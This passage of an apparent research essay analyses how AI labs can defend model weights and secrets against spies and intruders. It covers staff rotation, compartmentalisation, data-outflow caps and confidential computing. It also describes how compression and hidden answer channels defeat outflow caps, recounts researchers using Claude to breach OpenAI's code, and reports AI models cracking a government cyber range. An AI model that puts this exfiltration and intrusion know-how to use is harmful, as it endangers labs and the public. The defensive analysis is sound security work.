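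Recruiting repeatedly is also risky for the service, since any employee it approaches may report it. If 20% of approaches are reported, a service that needs one recruit has an 80% chance of avoiding a report, but this falls to 33% if it needs a new recruit every year for five years. Money is less of an obstacle. If recruiting an engineer costs $1 million and a year of their access is worth $100 million, the service still gains $99 million when their access is cut from five years to one.

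Some secrets also become more valuable in combination, as when a spy learns over several years which research ideas failed and why. If what a spy learns is worth the square of their years in the post, one spy who stays for five years collects 25 units, while five spies who stay for one year each collect five in total. This advantage of rotation shrinks if the five work for the same service, which can combine their reports. It disappears for model weights, because a copy is worth the same whether the spy who steals it arrived last month or years ago.

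### Evidence from bribery and banking

The German government issued a directive in 1998 to rotate officials in posts vulnerable to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea in a laboratory game whose instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer a small bribe to a player acting as an official. The official could accept or refuse, and then chose between an honest decision and one that benefited the firm but cost each of the other 16 players money. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings from the game.

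An earlier version of the experiment kept 18 pairs together throughout. Abbink recruited another 54 participants, mostly students, and matched them with new partners at random in every round. The average bribe offered fell 43.7%, from 2.93 to 1.65 units of the game's currency. Officials made the harmful choice in 14.3% of rounds, down from 43.3%.

Later experiments also found that rotation affected officials, though its effect on the people bribing them was less consistent. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation made officials accept fewer bribes but didn't change the share of firms offering them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, bribed participants in both countries returned the favour less often when they faced strangers.

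These results don't transfer well to spies. Abbink's rotation worked by separating the two people who had to trust each other. Moving a lab employee to another team separates them from the secrets, but they can still meet the same intelligence officer.

Banks have a related practice. Many make employees in sensitive jobs take a week or more of leave, during which somebody else does their work. An embezzler usually has to keep altering records to hide the missing money, so a stand-in may find it. The best available numbers come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, and cover fraud in all industries. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) compares victims that had job rotation or mandatory leave with those that had neither:

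| | With rotation or mandatory leave | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Median time before discovery | 8 months | 12 months |

Only 27% of the victims had such a policy, and those that did may have been better run in other ways. All 18 controls ACFE examined were associated with lower losses, even a code of conduct, so it's hard to tell how much any one contributed. ACFE also lists refusing to take holidays as a warning sign, and the median loss in those cases was $250,000.

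Mandatory leave could catch a spy who has to keep something running, such as an administrator with a hidden account, because a stand-in might notice it. A stand-in would find no sign that a researcher had memorised a training method, since the lab still has its own copy.

### How long spies last

Famous spies often kept spying for years, even when they changed jobs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed secrets to the Soviet Union between 1941 and 1949 while his work took him from Birmingham to New York, Los Alamos and Harwell. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and spent three of those years in Rome. Their job changes were roughly equivalent to rotation, though nobody moved them to stop their spying, and each new post gave them different secrets to pass on.

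We can't tell how long a typical spy lasts from cases like these, which are famous partly because they lasted so long. Lists of convictions also leave out spies who were never caught, just as dwell-time figures leave out undetected hackers. Some insiders finish much sooner. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* mentions a former Google engineer convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets and giving them to China. The indictment accused him of copying files for about a year. Yearly rotation might have limited what he could reach towards the end, but it probably wouldn't have prevented most of the theft.

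When people leave a sensitive post, a lab should move them to work that is clearly less sensitive. If two researchers swap secret projects and one is a spy, the spy gains access to both projects.

### What rotation costs

Abbink's experiment left out the drawbacks of rotation, although he lists several. Officials have to settle into new jobs, training costs rise, and people who must cover more kinds of work may need higher salaries. These drawbacks would probably all be worse in AI research, where only a few people may understand why a training run keeps failing.

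Suppose a newcomer starts at half the productivity of the person they replaced and catches up steadily over six months. If a lab replaces everyone in a group of 100 each year, it loses 12.5 person-years of work annually, an eighth of the group's output. With three-year terms, the loss falls to about 4%. This assumes the lab can find enough capable people. Yearly rotation needs 500 people over five years unless some return to their old posts, and a lab may not employ that many who could do the work.

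Rotation also increases the number of people who know the secrets. Dean points out that a rival may obtain secrets by poaching employees. After five years of yearly rotation, 400 people outside the sensitive posts would know something valuable, and some would leave the company because they no longer had the most interesting jobs. Mint reports that employees often move between AI companies, and that xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, alleging that he took confidential files.

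It is uncertain whether a lab would accept slower research. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Reuters, thinks competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Anthropic's recent behaviour suggests otherwise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that the company said it had delayed training its next base model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. However, a one-off delay is easier to accept than permanently losing an eighth of a team's work.

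### Limiting access without moving people

Reducing the number of people with access avoids some of these problems. At Dean's rate, cutting the group from 100 to 50 lowers the chance that it includes a spy from 39% to 22%, and cutting it to 20 lowers the chance to 10%. It also means fewer people can leave with the secrets. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights will concentrate on the people who can still reach them. Dean allows for this by assuming that the share of spies stays roughly constant as the lab tightens security. Splitting research so that each person knows only part of it (compartmentalisation) would reduce what any one person can give away.

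Access can also expire while the person stays in their job. If each of 100 researchers needs the weights for one month a year, and the lab removes their permission afterwards, only about eight have access at once. The expected number of spies among them is 0.04. A spy will still get access eventually, but they'll have to request it, give a reason and finish copying within the month.

Two-person approval is stronger against the theft of weights. If nobody can export them without a colleague's consent, a lone spy has to deceive that colleague. The chance that a fixed group of 100 includes at least two spies is about 9%, compared with 39% for at least one. Rotation weakens this protection somewhat. If the lab replaces the whole group every year, the chance that two spies serve together at some point in five years is 38%.

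A lab can instead rotate the approvers by having software choose one at random for each request. A spy then can't rely on a friend or a fellow spy to approve everything, and each refusal by an honest colleague may draw attention. This resembles Abbink's experiment much more closely than moving staff does, because it repeatedly separates two people who would need to cooperate. It still fails if approvers approve requests without checking them, and it doesn't protect anything a spy can remember.

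Continuing vetting looks for changes after someone joins, such as unexplained money or a new relationship with a foreign official. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, told Mint that the traditional approach of checking people's identity and then trusting them can miss threats that develop later. But false alarms are a serious problem here too. Suppose a lab with 1,000 employees has five spies, and its checks identify four of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. The lab then has about 54 suspects, about 50 of them innocent. It should look into each case discreetly before restricting anyone's work.

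Nationality is a crude way to screen for spies. Some Trump administration officials regard the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness, according to Mint, which also notes that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Suppose 300 of those 1,000 employees are Chinese and four of the five spies are among them. Barring all 300 would punish 296 innocent people and leave one spy in place. Ames was an American with a security clearance, so a lab that watched only foreigners would have missed him.

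The lab would also lose researchers it needs. Anthropic warned in its filing that immigration restrictions could make it harder to recruit and keep skilled staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Rotation and mandatory leave have the advantage that the lab can apply them to everyone in a given post without treating anyone as a suspect.

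### What labs do now

The big labs have started to treat espionage by their own staff as a serious threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November 2026. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and it uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

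AI labs' hiring for counterintelligence work has grown quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, showing that Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The jobs have also become more senior. In early 2024, OpenAI wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, according to the Chinese article *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (虎嗅网, 2026). Its current advert for a senior investigator requires eight years and a US security clearance. The investigator will run months-long investigations that combine computer records with interviews, and will also check suppliers.

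Anthropic wrote in its filing with the SEC, the US financial regulator, that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on people who already work there. Rotation gives that pressure less time to work, because people serve shorter terms. But an applicant with a false identity is a spy from the first day, and each vacancy that rotation creates and the lab fills from outside gives such applicants another chance to be hired.

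OpenAI's recording-device case doesn't fit either description well. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that the engineer pleaded not guilty on November 6 to illegally intercepting communications. If the allegation is true, he needed only a way into the conference room, not a sensitive job. OpenAI's turnstiles and separate meeting areas might stop someone from doing the same thing, but rotating the people who handle model weights would not.

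No AI lab is publicly known to rotate staff for security, though some may do so privately. A lab that wanted to try could start with the administrators who run its login systems and weight storage. Their access can carry over from one model to the next, and a successor could find any hidden accounts or scripts they had left running. Their work is also probably easier to hand over than a researcher's.

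## Barriers between a foothold and the weights

If the administrators of a lab's office network can't reach the model weights, neither can a spy among those administrators or an intruder who has taken over their accounts. So as an alternative to keeping intruders out or removing them, a lab can make their foothold useless for stealing the weights.

Inner barriers weaken the argument for eviction. An intruder who gets in will get every model only if a foothold somewhere in the lab keeps giving them a way to reach the weights and copy them out. In the earlier example, the chances of still being inside, reaching the new weights and copying them unnoticed were 80% each, which gave the intruder a 51% chance of getting the next model. If inner barriers cut the chances of reaching and copying the weights to 20% each, the overall chance falls to about 3% (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2), even if the lab does nothing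 to shorten the intruder's stay. To get the same result from eviction alone, the lab would have to cut the chance that the intruder is still inside from 80% to 5%.

The 3% figure holds only if no single weakness defeats both barriers. If the same account controls access to the weights and the limits on outgoing data, an intruder who takes over that account gets past both. The chance of theft is then about 16%.

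### Separate networks and narrow routes

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written with help from security staff at the leading labs, sets out a detailed plan for such barriers. Under this plan, the lab develops and trains its models on a network with no connection to any outside network. Inside it, smaller areas called Weight Enclaves contain the machines that need the weights. To reach the weights, an intruder who is reading the company's email would have to cross into the isolated network and then into an enclave.

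The separation is never complete, because training data, software and replacement parts still have to come in. A tampered update like the one in the SolarWinds hack could come in with them. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it for malicious content, but they admit that even the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. A lab with several sites also has to link them. The draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. It leaves open whether this would protect a long-distance link from a state.

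A lab can also restrict access to an enclave. Only programs that the lab has tested and digitally signed may run there, and nobody may type in new code and run it on the spot. People outside the enclave can only send the model questions and get answers back. A thief with a researcher's password could then use the model but not copy it.

Allowing only approved programs to run in the enclaves fails if one of those programs has a flaw, or if the intruder controls the system that signs them. An intruder may also be able to combine several harmless approved operations into a harmful one. The restrictions would slow down researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they need the weights and would have to wait for the lab to test each new tool. Other experiments can run on confined machines outside the enclaves, without a full human review of the code.

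### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are big, so a lab can make them slow to steal by capping how fast data can leave an enclave. To copy 10 terabytes in 90 days, a thief has to send about 1.3 megabytes a second without a break. If the hardware can't send data any faster, the theft takes at least 90 days. It takes longer if legitimate traffic uses part of the capacity. A thief who can use only a tenth of the capacity without standing out needs 900 days.

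The table uses the earlier time-to-theft formula to show how many intruders would stay long enough to finish copying the weights. It leaves out the time they need to find them.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 10 terabytes | Intruders with enough time if the average stay is a year | If the average stay is 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 megabytes a second | 9 days | 98% | 74% |
| 1.3 megabytes a second | 90 days | 78% | 5% |
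| 0.13 megabytes a second | 900 days | 8% | Almost none |

In the middle row, the cap stops few thefts at a lab that takes a year to remove intruders but most thefts at a lab that takes a month. A moderate cap therefore makes fast detection more valuable. A very low cap protects even a slow lab, and Thiergart and colleagues want limits low enough to work when detection fails completely.

The lowest workable cap depends on what the site does. Suppose 100 million people each receive ten pages of text, about 30 kilobytes, from a model every day. The site serving them has to send out 3 terabytes a day, and at that rate 10 terabytes could leave in just over three days. A training site, where new models first appear, mostly sends out results and reports, so its cap can be far lower.

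The lab still has to move finished models to the sites that serve customers. Thiergart and colleagues would have staff use encrypted drives to carry anything too large for the cap, but a thief could try to steal or swap the drives. They also warn that the rule may make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, since those sites have to exchange huge amounts of data.

### What compression does to the cap

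A cap on outbound data works only if the weights are much larger than everything else the lab needs to send out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a thief could make them. Companies that compress their own models need the result to run efficiently straight away, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training.

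Brown and colleagues compressed two small public models, repaired them and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The reductions below are relative to weights stored at 16 bits per number.

| Model | Reduction in size | Score before | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 8-fold | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 14-fold | 56.5% | 54.9% |
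| 1.5 billion parameters | 28-fold | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 5-fold | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 7-fold | 70.5% | 61.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 11-fold | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The smaller model did remarkably well, and repairing it took only about 0.01% as much text as its original training. The larger model lost much more, perhaps partly because its repair used a twentieth as much text. Brown and colleagues claim 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", but that seems too strong given these scores. The highest ratios are based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals. By that measure, larger models were easier to compress, and one with 70 billion parameters might shrink 160-fold, but Brown and colleagues didn't test whether it still worked well. A multiple-choice exam also can't show whether a repaired frontier model could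 still do long tasks, in which small errors add up.

Even at the lower figure, compression makes caps much less effective. If a thief can shrink 10 terabytes 16-fold, copying the weights out takes less than six days at 1.3 megabytes a second. At a lab where intruders stay 30 days on average, the share who have enough time rises from 5% to 83%. To make the theft take 90 days again, the lab would have to lower the cap to about 80 kilobytes a second, or to 13 against 100-fold compression. Some labs may already store their weights in a compact form, so a thief would gain less by compressing them. Either way, a lab should base its cap on the size of the smallest copy still worth stealing.

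Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it might take to steal the weights from a site that serves the public. They assumed a model about the size of GPT-4 and a thief who has already reached the weights and hides pieces of them in the model's answers to 200,000 fake users. On these assumptions, a theft through text alone takes about 16 years without compression and six months with 32-fold compression. If each user also gets one image a day, it takes about four months without compression and four days with it. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the systems that produce images and sound from the machines that hold the weights, and limiting what passes between them.

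The estimate assumes that the lab has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, no matter how active the thief is. It also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights inside the lab, which the lab might notice. The usefulness of a damaged copy also depends on who steals it. A rival whose own models are six months behind may gain little from a model that has lost some of its ability, but someone who wants a dangerous capability may not mind the loss.

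Brown and colleagues tried several defences. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records which site a copy came from and when. They could still read it after a short period of further training, but they didn't test it against a thief trying to remove it. After a theft, a watermark could show a lab where to look for the intruder, but only if the lab obtained the stolen copy, which a state that keeps the model secret is unlikely to allow.

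### Confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware

Someone who controls a server can normally read everything in its memory, including weights in use. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The weights arrive at an AI chip in encrypted form, and the chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to prove which software it is running. If that software is approved, a separate system releases the key to the weights. The chip decrypts the weights in an area that the rest of the server can't read, so an intruder who controls the server sees only encrypted data.

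Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes one version in which the AI chip provides the protected area and another in which the server's main processor provides it and extends it to the chip. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip to protect itself, so that the weights stay safe even if an intruder controls the rest of the machine. They point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of this protection.

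Confidential computing doesn't protect the weights from approved software. An intruder who gets a malicious program onto the approved list can have the chip decrypt the weights for it. The makers of current AI chips also don't claim to protect against physical attacks on the chip.

Tamper-resistant hardware makes it much harder for a technician or a burglar to extract the weights from a machine. A chip can detect that someone is opening it and erase its keys, and shielded racks can block the faint radio signals that reveal what a computer is doing. These measures don't help if an attacker altered the chip at the factory, because the altered chip may be able to bypass every other protection.

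A lab can't add most of these features later, because chip makers have to design them in before production, which takes years. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts hardware security first on its list of needs for a national programme to protect AI systems.

### How far the SL5 Standard goes

The task force behind the standard wants labs to be able to reach level 5, RAND's highest security level, by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In a talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that level 5 will probably arrive only after AI has started to automate AI research.

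The draft, dated March 2026, covers networks, buildings, machines, staff and suppliers, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It divides staff into five tiers by what they can access. People in the third tier must report foreign contacts, those in the fourth must also report travel, and those in the fifth accept restrictions that last even after they leave. Only fifth-tier staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two must be present. The lab rescreens them every 13 months and the lowest tier every 18 months.

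Thiergart and colleagues are open about what they don't know. Private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as governments can, so the fifth tier may need government help. The draft doesn't specify how low the cap on outgoing data should be, and suitable chips may not be ready in time. It also lets a lab's own security chief certify the buildings, which may provide little assurance.

The draft has very little on finding and removing intruders. It requires alarms in the protected rooms, close monitoring of the most trusted staff and continuous checks on the software that the AI chips run. It mostly refers to existing US government controls for detecting and responding to data theft, and none of its ten groups of requirements covers incident response or recovery. This may be because the first version leaves out anything a lab could set up quickly. A lab that met every requirement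 would still need a separate plan for removing an intruder who had got into an enclave.

### Secrets that fit on a page

These barriers protect algorithmic secrets much less than they protect weights. At 1.3 megabytes a second, ten kilobytes of notes can leave in less than a hundredth of a second. To stretch that to 90 days, a lab would have to limit outgoing data to one byte every 13 minutes. A researcher can also memorize the secrets.

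Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to get at a lab's secrets. Of these, 38 came from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six they added include reading a screen over someone's shoulder and coaxing information out of an employee in conversation. The experts worried most about people, including those who accidentally reveal something at a conference.

The report's main answer is compartmentalisation. Each of its five security levels divides research more strictly than the one below:

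| Level | How the lab divides its secrets | What this costs researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It doesn't | Very little |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Very little |
| 3 | Each compartment has a code name and an access list, and software enforces the list and records transfers | Noticeable limits, such as no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system blocks leaks between them | Travel limits, remote work only from approved places and no outside AI coding assistants |
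| 5 | The most sensitive compartments have their own staff, systems and suppliers | No remote work, and possibly living on site |

In one of their examples, a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how the data affects a secret training method. In a lab without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat that dozens of people can read. At level 3, someone cleared for the method writes a summary that leaves out how it works, and the software records the transfer. An intruder in the data team's systems then gets only the summary.

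Compartments work less well against several spies than against one. Suppose 1,000 employees know all of a lab's secrets and five of them are spies, as Dean's rate implies. If the lab divides the people and the secrets into ten equal compartments, each spy learns only a tenth of the secrets. But if the five are spread at random and work for the same service, that service still learns about 41% of the secrets on average. AI tools can also undo the separation, since a coding assistant that can read every compartment may pass one team's work to another.

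The experts broadly agreed that strong compartmentalisation would be expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worthwhile. Thiergart thinks the extreme form common in US government programmes would slow AI companies down too much. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields, which level 5 makes difficult. A lab could reasonably choose strict barriers for its weights, which few people need to access, and looser ones for most of its research.

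### Barriers need upkeep

An intruder who can't reach the weights today can keep trying. If they have a 2% chance each month of finding a way past a barrier, they have a 22% chance over a year and a 52% chance over three years. Removing them sooner gives them less time, so eviction is useful even to a lab with good barriers.

Barriers also weaken over time. Someone adds a temporary connection and forgets to remove it, or a researcher changes jobs and keeps their old permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for some of this at level 4, where labs replace hardware at fixed intervals, rotate people through the most powerful posts and have independent testers attack each compartment. RAND's newer advice on secrets is closer to the argument for eviction than its 2024 overview, which didn't include scheduled rotation.

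A cap on outgoing data also needs regular review, because a better compression method can suddenly make it too high. Thiergart and colleagues include tests in which a lab tries to get data out past its own defences, but let the lab decide how often to run them. A test using a dummy file the size of a compressed model would show whether the cap works and whether anyone notices the attempt.

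## What making first entry harder still contributes

Inner barriers and eviction both deal with attackers who are already inside. Making first entry harder probably can't keep a top-tier state attacker out forever, but it helps in other ways, some of which make intruders easier to find and remove. People who would spend on detection first have a counterargument to each of these points.

### Weaker attackers and the alarms they cause

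Most people who attack a lab don't work for a leading intelligence service, and prompt software updates, strong authentication and checks on suppliers stop most of them. A lab that neglected these measures would have criminals and smaller states in its network too, and any of them could sell what they stole to a bigger state.

Every serious lab seems to have these basics already, so another dollar spent on them probably buys less security than the first did. But a lab also has to keep the basics working on every machine it owns, and attackers may need only one machine that it forgot.

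Preventing minor break-ins also gives analysts more time to hunt for careful intruders. If a lab has 50 minor break-ins a year and each occupies two analysts for a week, preventing 45 of them would save 90 analyst-weeks, or almost a year's work for two full-time analysts.

However, in the earlier example with one malicious session in a million, almost all the alarms came from employees, and keeping attackers out wouldn't reduce those. AI can also do much of the sorting. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that AI examines almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person does. Prevention reduces false alarms triggered by employees only when it narrows what employees can do. For example, if a lab lets staff log in only from company laptops, analysts don't have to work out whether a login from an unknown computer was an intruder or an employee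 on holiday.

### Costlier attacks and slower returns

If a lab blocks the cheap ways in, a state has to use expensive ones. The security newsletter tl;dr sec mentions brokers paying $500,000 for a single flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. An unknown flaw also loses much of its value once a victim discovers it and the maker fixes it, so an intelligence service may save its best ones for a few important targets.

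A sufficiently important lab will be one of those targets, though, and $500,000 is only 0.05% of RAND's $1 billion upper limit for a top-priority operation. Expensive methods also tend to be harder to detect. For example, a recruited employee sets off fewer alarms than a criminal with a stolen password. A lab that improves only prevention could therefore end up with fewer intruders, each harder to find.

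Prevention still matters after an eviction, because the intruder may try to return. Midnight Blizzard kept attacking Microsoft with passwords from stolen emails. Although supporters of detection can count closing the attacker's route as part of eviction, a lab that closes only the route its investigators traced may have the same intruder back within weeks. An intruder who has spent a year inside has probably noticed several other weaknesses. Harder entry also helps with deterrence: in FlipIt, a lab can deter attackers with less frequent resets if each break-in takes more resources.

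### When the first theft matters most

Prevention also delays the first theft. Suppose again that an attacker takes two years on average to get in, stays for a year on average and needs three months to steal a model. If nobody is inside at the start, the average time until the first theft is

(1/*a* + (1 − e^(−*rt*))/*r*) ÷ e^(−*rt*)

The part in brackets is the average length of one attempt, from the start of the wait outside until the attacker finishes the theft or loses access. Dividing it by the chance that a stay is long enough to finish the theft accounts for failed attempts.

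| Change | Average time until first theft | Chance of a theft within two years | Share of new models an established intruder can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 years | 49% | 26% |
| Halve the entry rate | 5.4 years | 29% | 16% |
| Double the removal rate | 3.6 years | 41% | 12% |

Halving the entry rate is clearly better at preventing or delaying a first theft. This matters if the lab already has a model that could do terrible harm, or if only a couple of years remain before AI settles which country is more powerful. It also matters if a thief could use a stolen model for its own AI research and so wouldn't need to steal the next one.

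The first theft may depend on an intruder who is already inside, in which case stronger prevention would come too late to stop it. Harris and Harris believe every leading American lab already has such an intruder. Removing new intruders within a month would also stop most of them before they finished a theft that takes three months.

The decisive model may also not exist yet. A lab that expects to finish it next spring mainly needs to have no established intruder when the model is finished, so the last column of the table applies and faster removal helps more than prevention. The lab could schedule a full rebuild for the week before. Prevention is more useful again if the finished model stays valuable and exposed for years.

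The case for eviction is strongest when a lab produces many generations of models and each soon loses its value. If a lab finishes a model every six months for five years, a single theft takes one of its ten models, while an intruder who never leaves could take all ten. Delaying an intruder also helps in this case. Suppose a stolen model is worth $100 million to a rival on the day the lab finishes it, and that its value falls at a constant rate to zero over the next six months. If the lab evicts an intruder just before that day, and the intruder needs three months to get back in and copy the model, the stolen copy is worth only $50 million.

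### How three researchers got into OpenAI

Mint describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's private code in July 2026. They did it to find and report flaws.

On July 23 the researchers found a flaw in how OpenAI's public discussion forum processed certain image files. The forum runs on software from another company, Discourse. The researchers asked a special version of Claude Opus 4.8, available to qualified security professionals, to write code that would exploit the flaw, but it failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had written code that worked.

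The researchers could now get into the server that hosted the forum. It held users' authentication tokens, strings of characters that let people into online services. To the researchers' surprise, these tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* reports that one employee had connected their account to the company's code store, so the researchers could use ChatGPT to read files there and suggest changes.

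The researchers had reached a repository named Monorepo. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Mint that the repository contains many of the company's algorithmic secrets but that they don't think it contains model weights. The researchers proposed adding their team's name to a documentation file to prove they had been there, and then stopped. OpenAI didn't accept the change and says its review found only "limited reads" of the repository's metadata and code changes.

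Discourse fixed its flaw the day it learned of it. OpenAI fixed its own about 14 hours after the researchers' report, according to The Hacker News, and paid them $6,500 on September 1. OpenAI said the payment was for the flaw on its side, not for the attack on the forum, which its rules for researchers didn't allow. According to SecurityWeek, a 2025 expansion of OpenAI's security programme offered up to $100,000 for the most serious discoveries. A foreign intelligence service would probably have paid far more than $6,500 for a way to read a leading lab's algorithmic secrets.

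Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, blames poor prevention. A fix for the image flaw already existed, but nobody had treated it as a security update, so the forum's server didn't have it. The forum's tokens also shouldn't have given access to anything else. People still did important parts of the work, including choosing the target. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they carried out the later steps by hand.

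The case also gives reason to doubt detection. TechRadar reports that the researchers spent two months trying the same image flaw on several large companies. They sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the programs that processed them, yet they know of only one company, Shopify, that noticed. Others may have noticed without telling them. A thief who wanted OpenAI's weights would have had to spend longer inside and get past more barriers, giving the company more chances to detect them, but one who wanted its training methods might have needed only an afternoon.

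An incident two months earlier shows how limits on each employee's access can help. In May, malware from tampered third-party software reached two OpenAI employees' devices. The Hacker News reports that the attackers took a small number of credentials from the code repositories the two employees could use. OpenAI said the attackers got no other code.

### What an AI-assisted attack costs

Hacktron's researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI models during their two-month project, not counting their own time. Independent hackers now do similar work routinely. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker (2026) describes an AI agent he and a colleague built, which found 126 flaws in five months. He says that since December 2025 a skilled hacker has been able to spend hundreds of dollars on AI and earn thousands in rewards. Criminals can get similar help. The security firm ThreatDown told Mint that access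 to accounts like those the Hacktron researchers used sells for as little as $800.

The best test of what AI can do after getting in comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the results AISI published in December. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI hadn't planted a route for them to find.

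| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. In results AISI published in May, one model solved The Last Ones, a much easier network, in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 solved it in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

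Zero Energy was easier than a real lab in several ways. AISI turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team to respond to alarms. AISI also disabled some of the standard Windows defences for technical reasons, and a setup mistake let the models reach protected systems straight away. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that breaking into a network is different from starting inside it.

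The test provides little evidence about how hard it is to get into a lab and more about how quickly an intruder can spread. It casts more doubt on inner barriers than on first-entry prevention. It didn't include a separate weight store with a cap on outgoing data, so it doesn't show whether the models could have stolen weights from one.

The results also bear on the first-theft argument, because for this ability, one theft at the right moment would have done most of the damage. Someone who stole GPT-5.6 Sol would have got a model that always failed this test. Someone who stole GPT-6 Astra would have got one that passed every time it finished, and also stealing GPT-6.2 Astra would mainly have made the attacks faster and cheaper.

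Other attackers may not need to steal anything, because anyone can download open-weight models. In AISI's 2025 tests, these models were six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now puts the gap at four to six months and expects open models as capable as Astra during 2027.

### Whether cheaper attacks make prevention hopeless

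Cheaper attacks probably mean more successful entries, but prevention still matters if AI also speeds up what attackers do once inside, because fast removal then loses its main advantage. For example, an attacker with AI might get in after six months on average rather than two years, and need a week rather than three months to steal a model, while the lab still takes a year on average to remove them.

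| Change | Share of new models an established intruder can take | Separate thefts a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.65 |
| Halve the entry rate | 49% | 0.49 |
| Double the removal rate | 48% | 0.96 |

When the attacker can steal a model within a week, doubling the removal rate and halving the entry rate protect about the same share of models, whereas faster removal was well ahead when theft took three months. Faster removal also leads to more separate thefts than doing nothing, because the attacker still has time to steal, loses access sooner and then gets in again. Prevention therefore becomes more important against this kind of attacker, unless the lab can slow down the theft itself. A cap on outgoing data can do that, because better hacking skills don't let an attacker send data through the cap any faster. If the cap keeps the theft at three months, doubling the removal rate leaves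 30% of models exposed and halving the entry rate leaves 39%.

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws before attackers do. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI's Codex Security tool examined 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 10,561 serious problems. Brockman asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. He argues that AI may end up helping defenders more than attackers, partly because it can learn to write much more secure code. However, his company, OpenAI, sells these tools, and a personal website is much simpler than a lab's systems.

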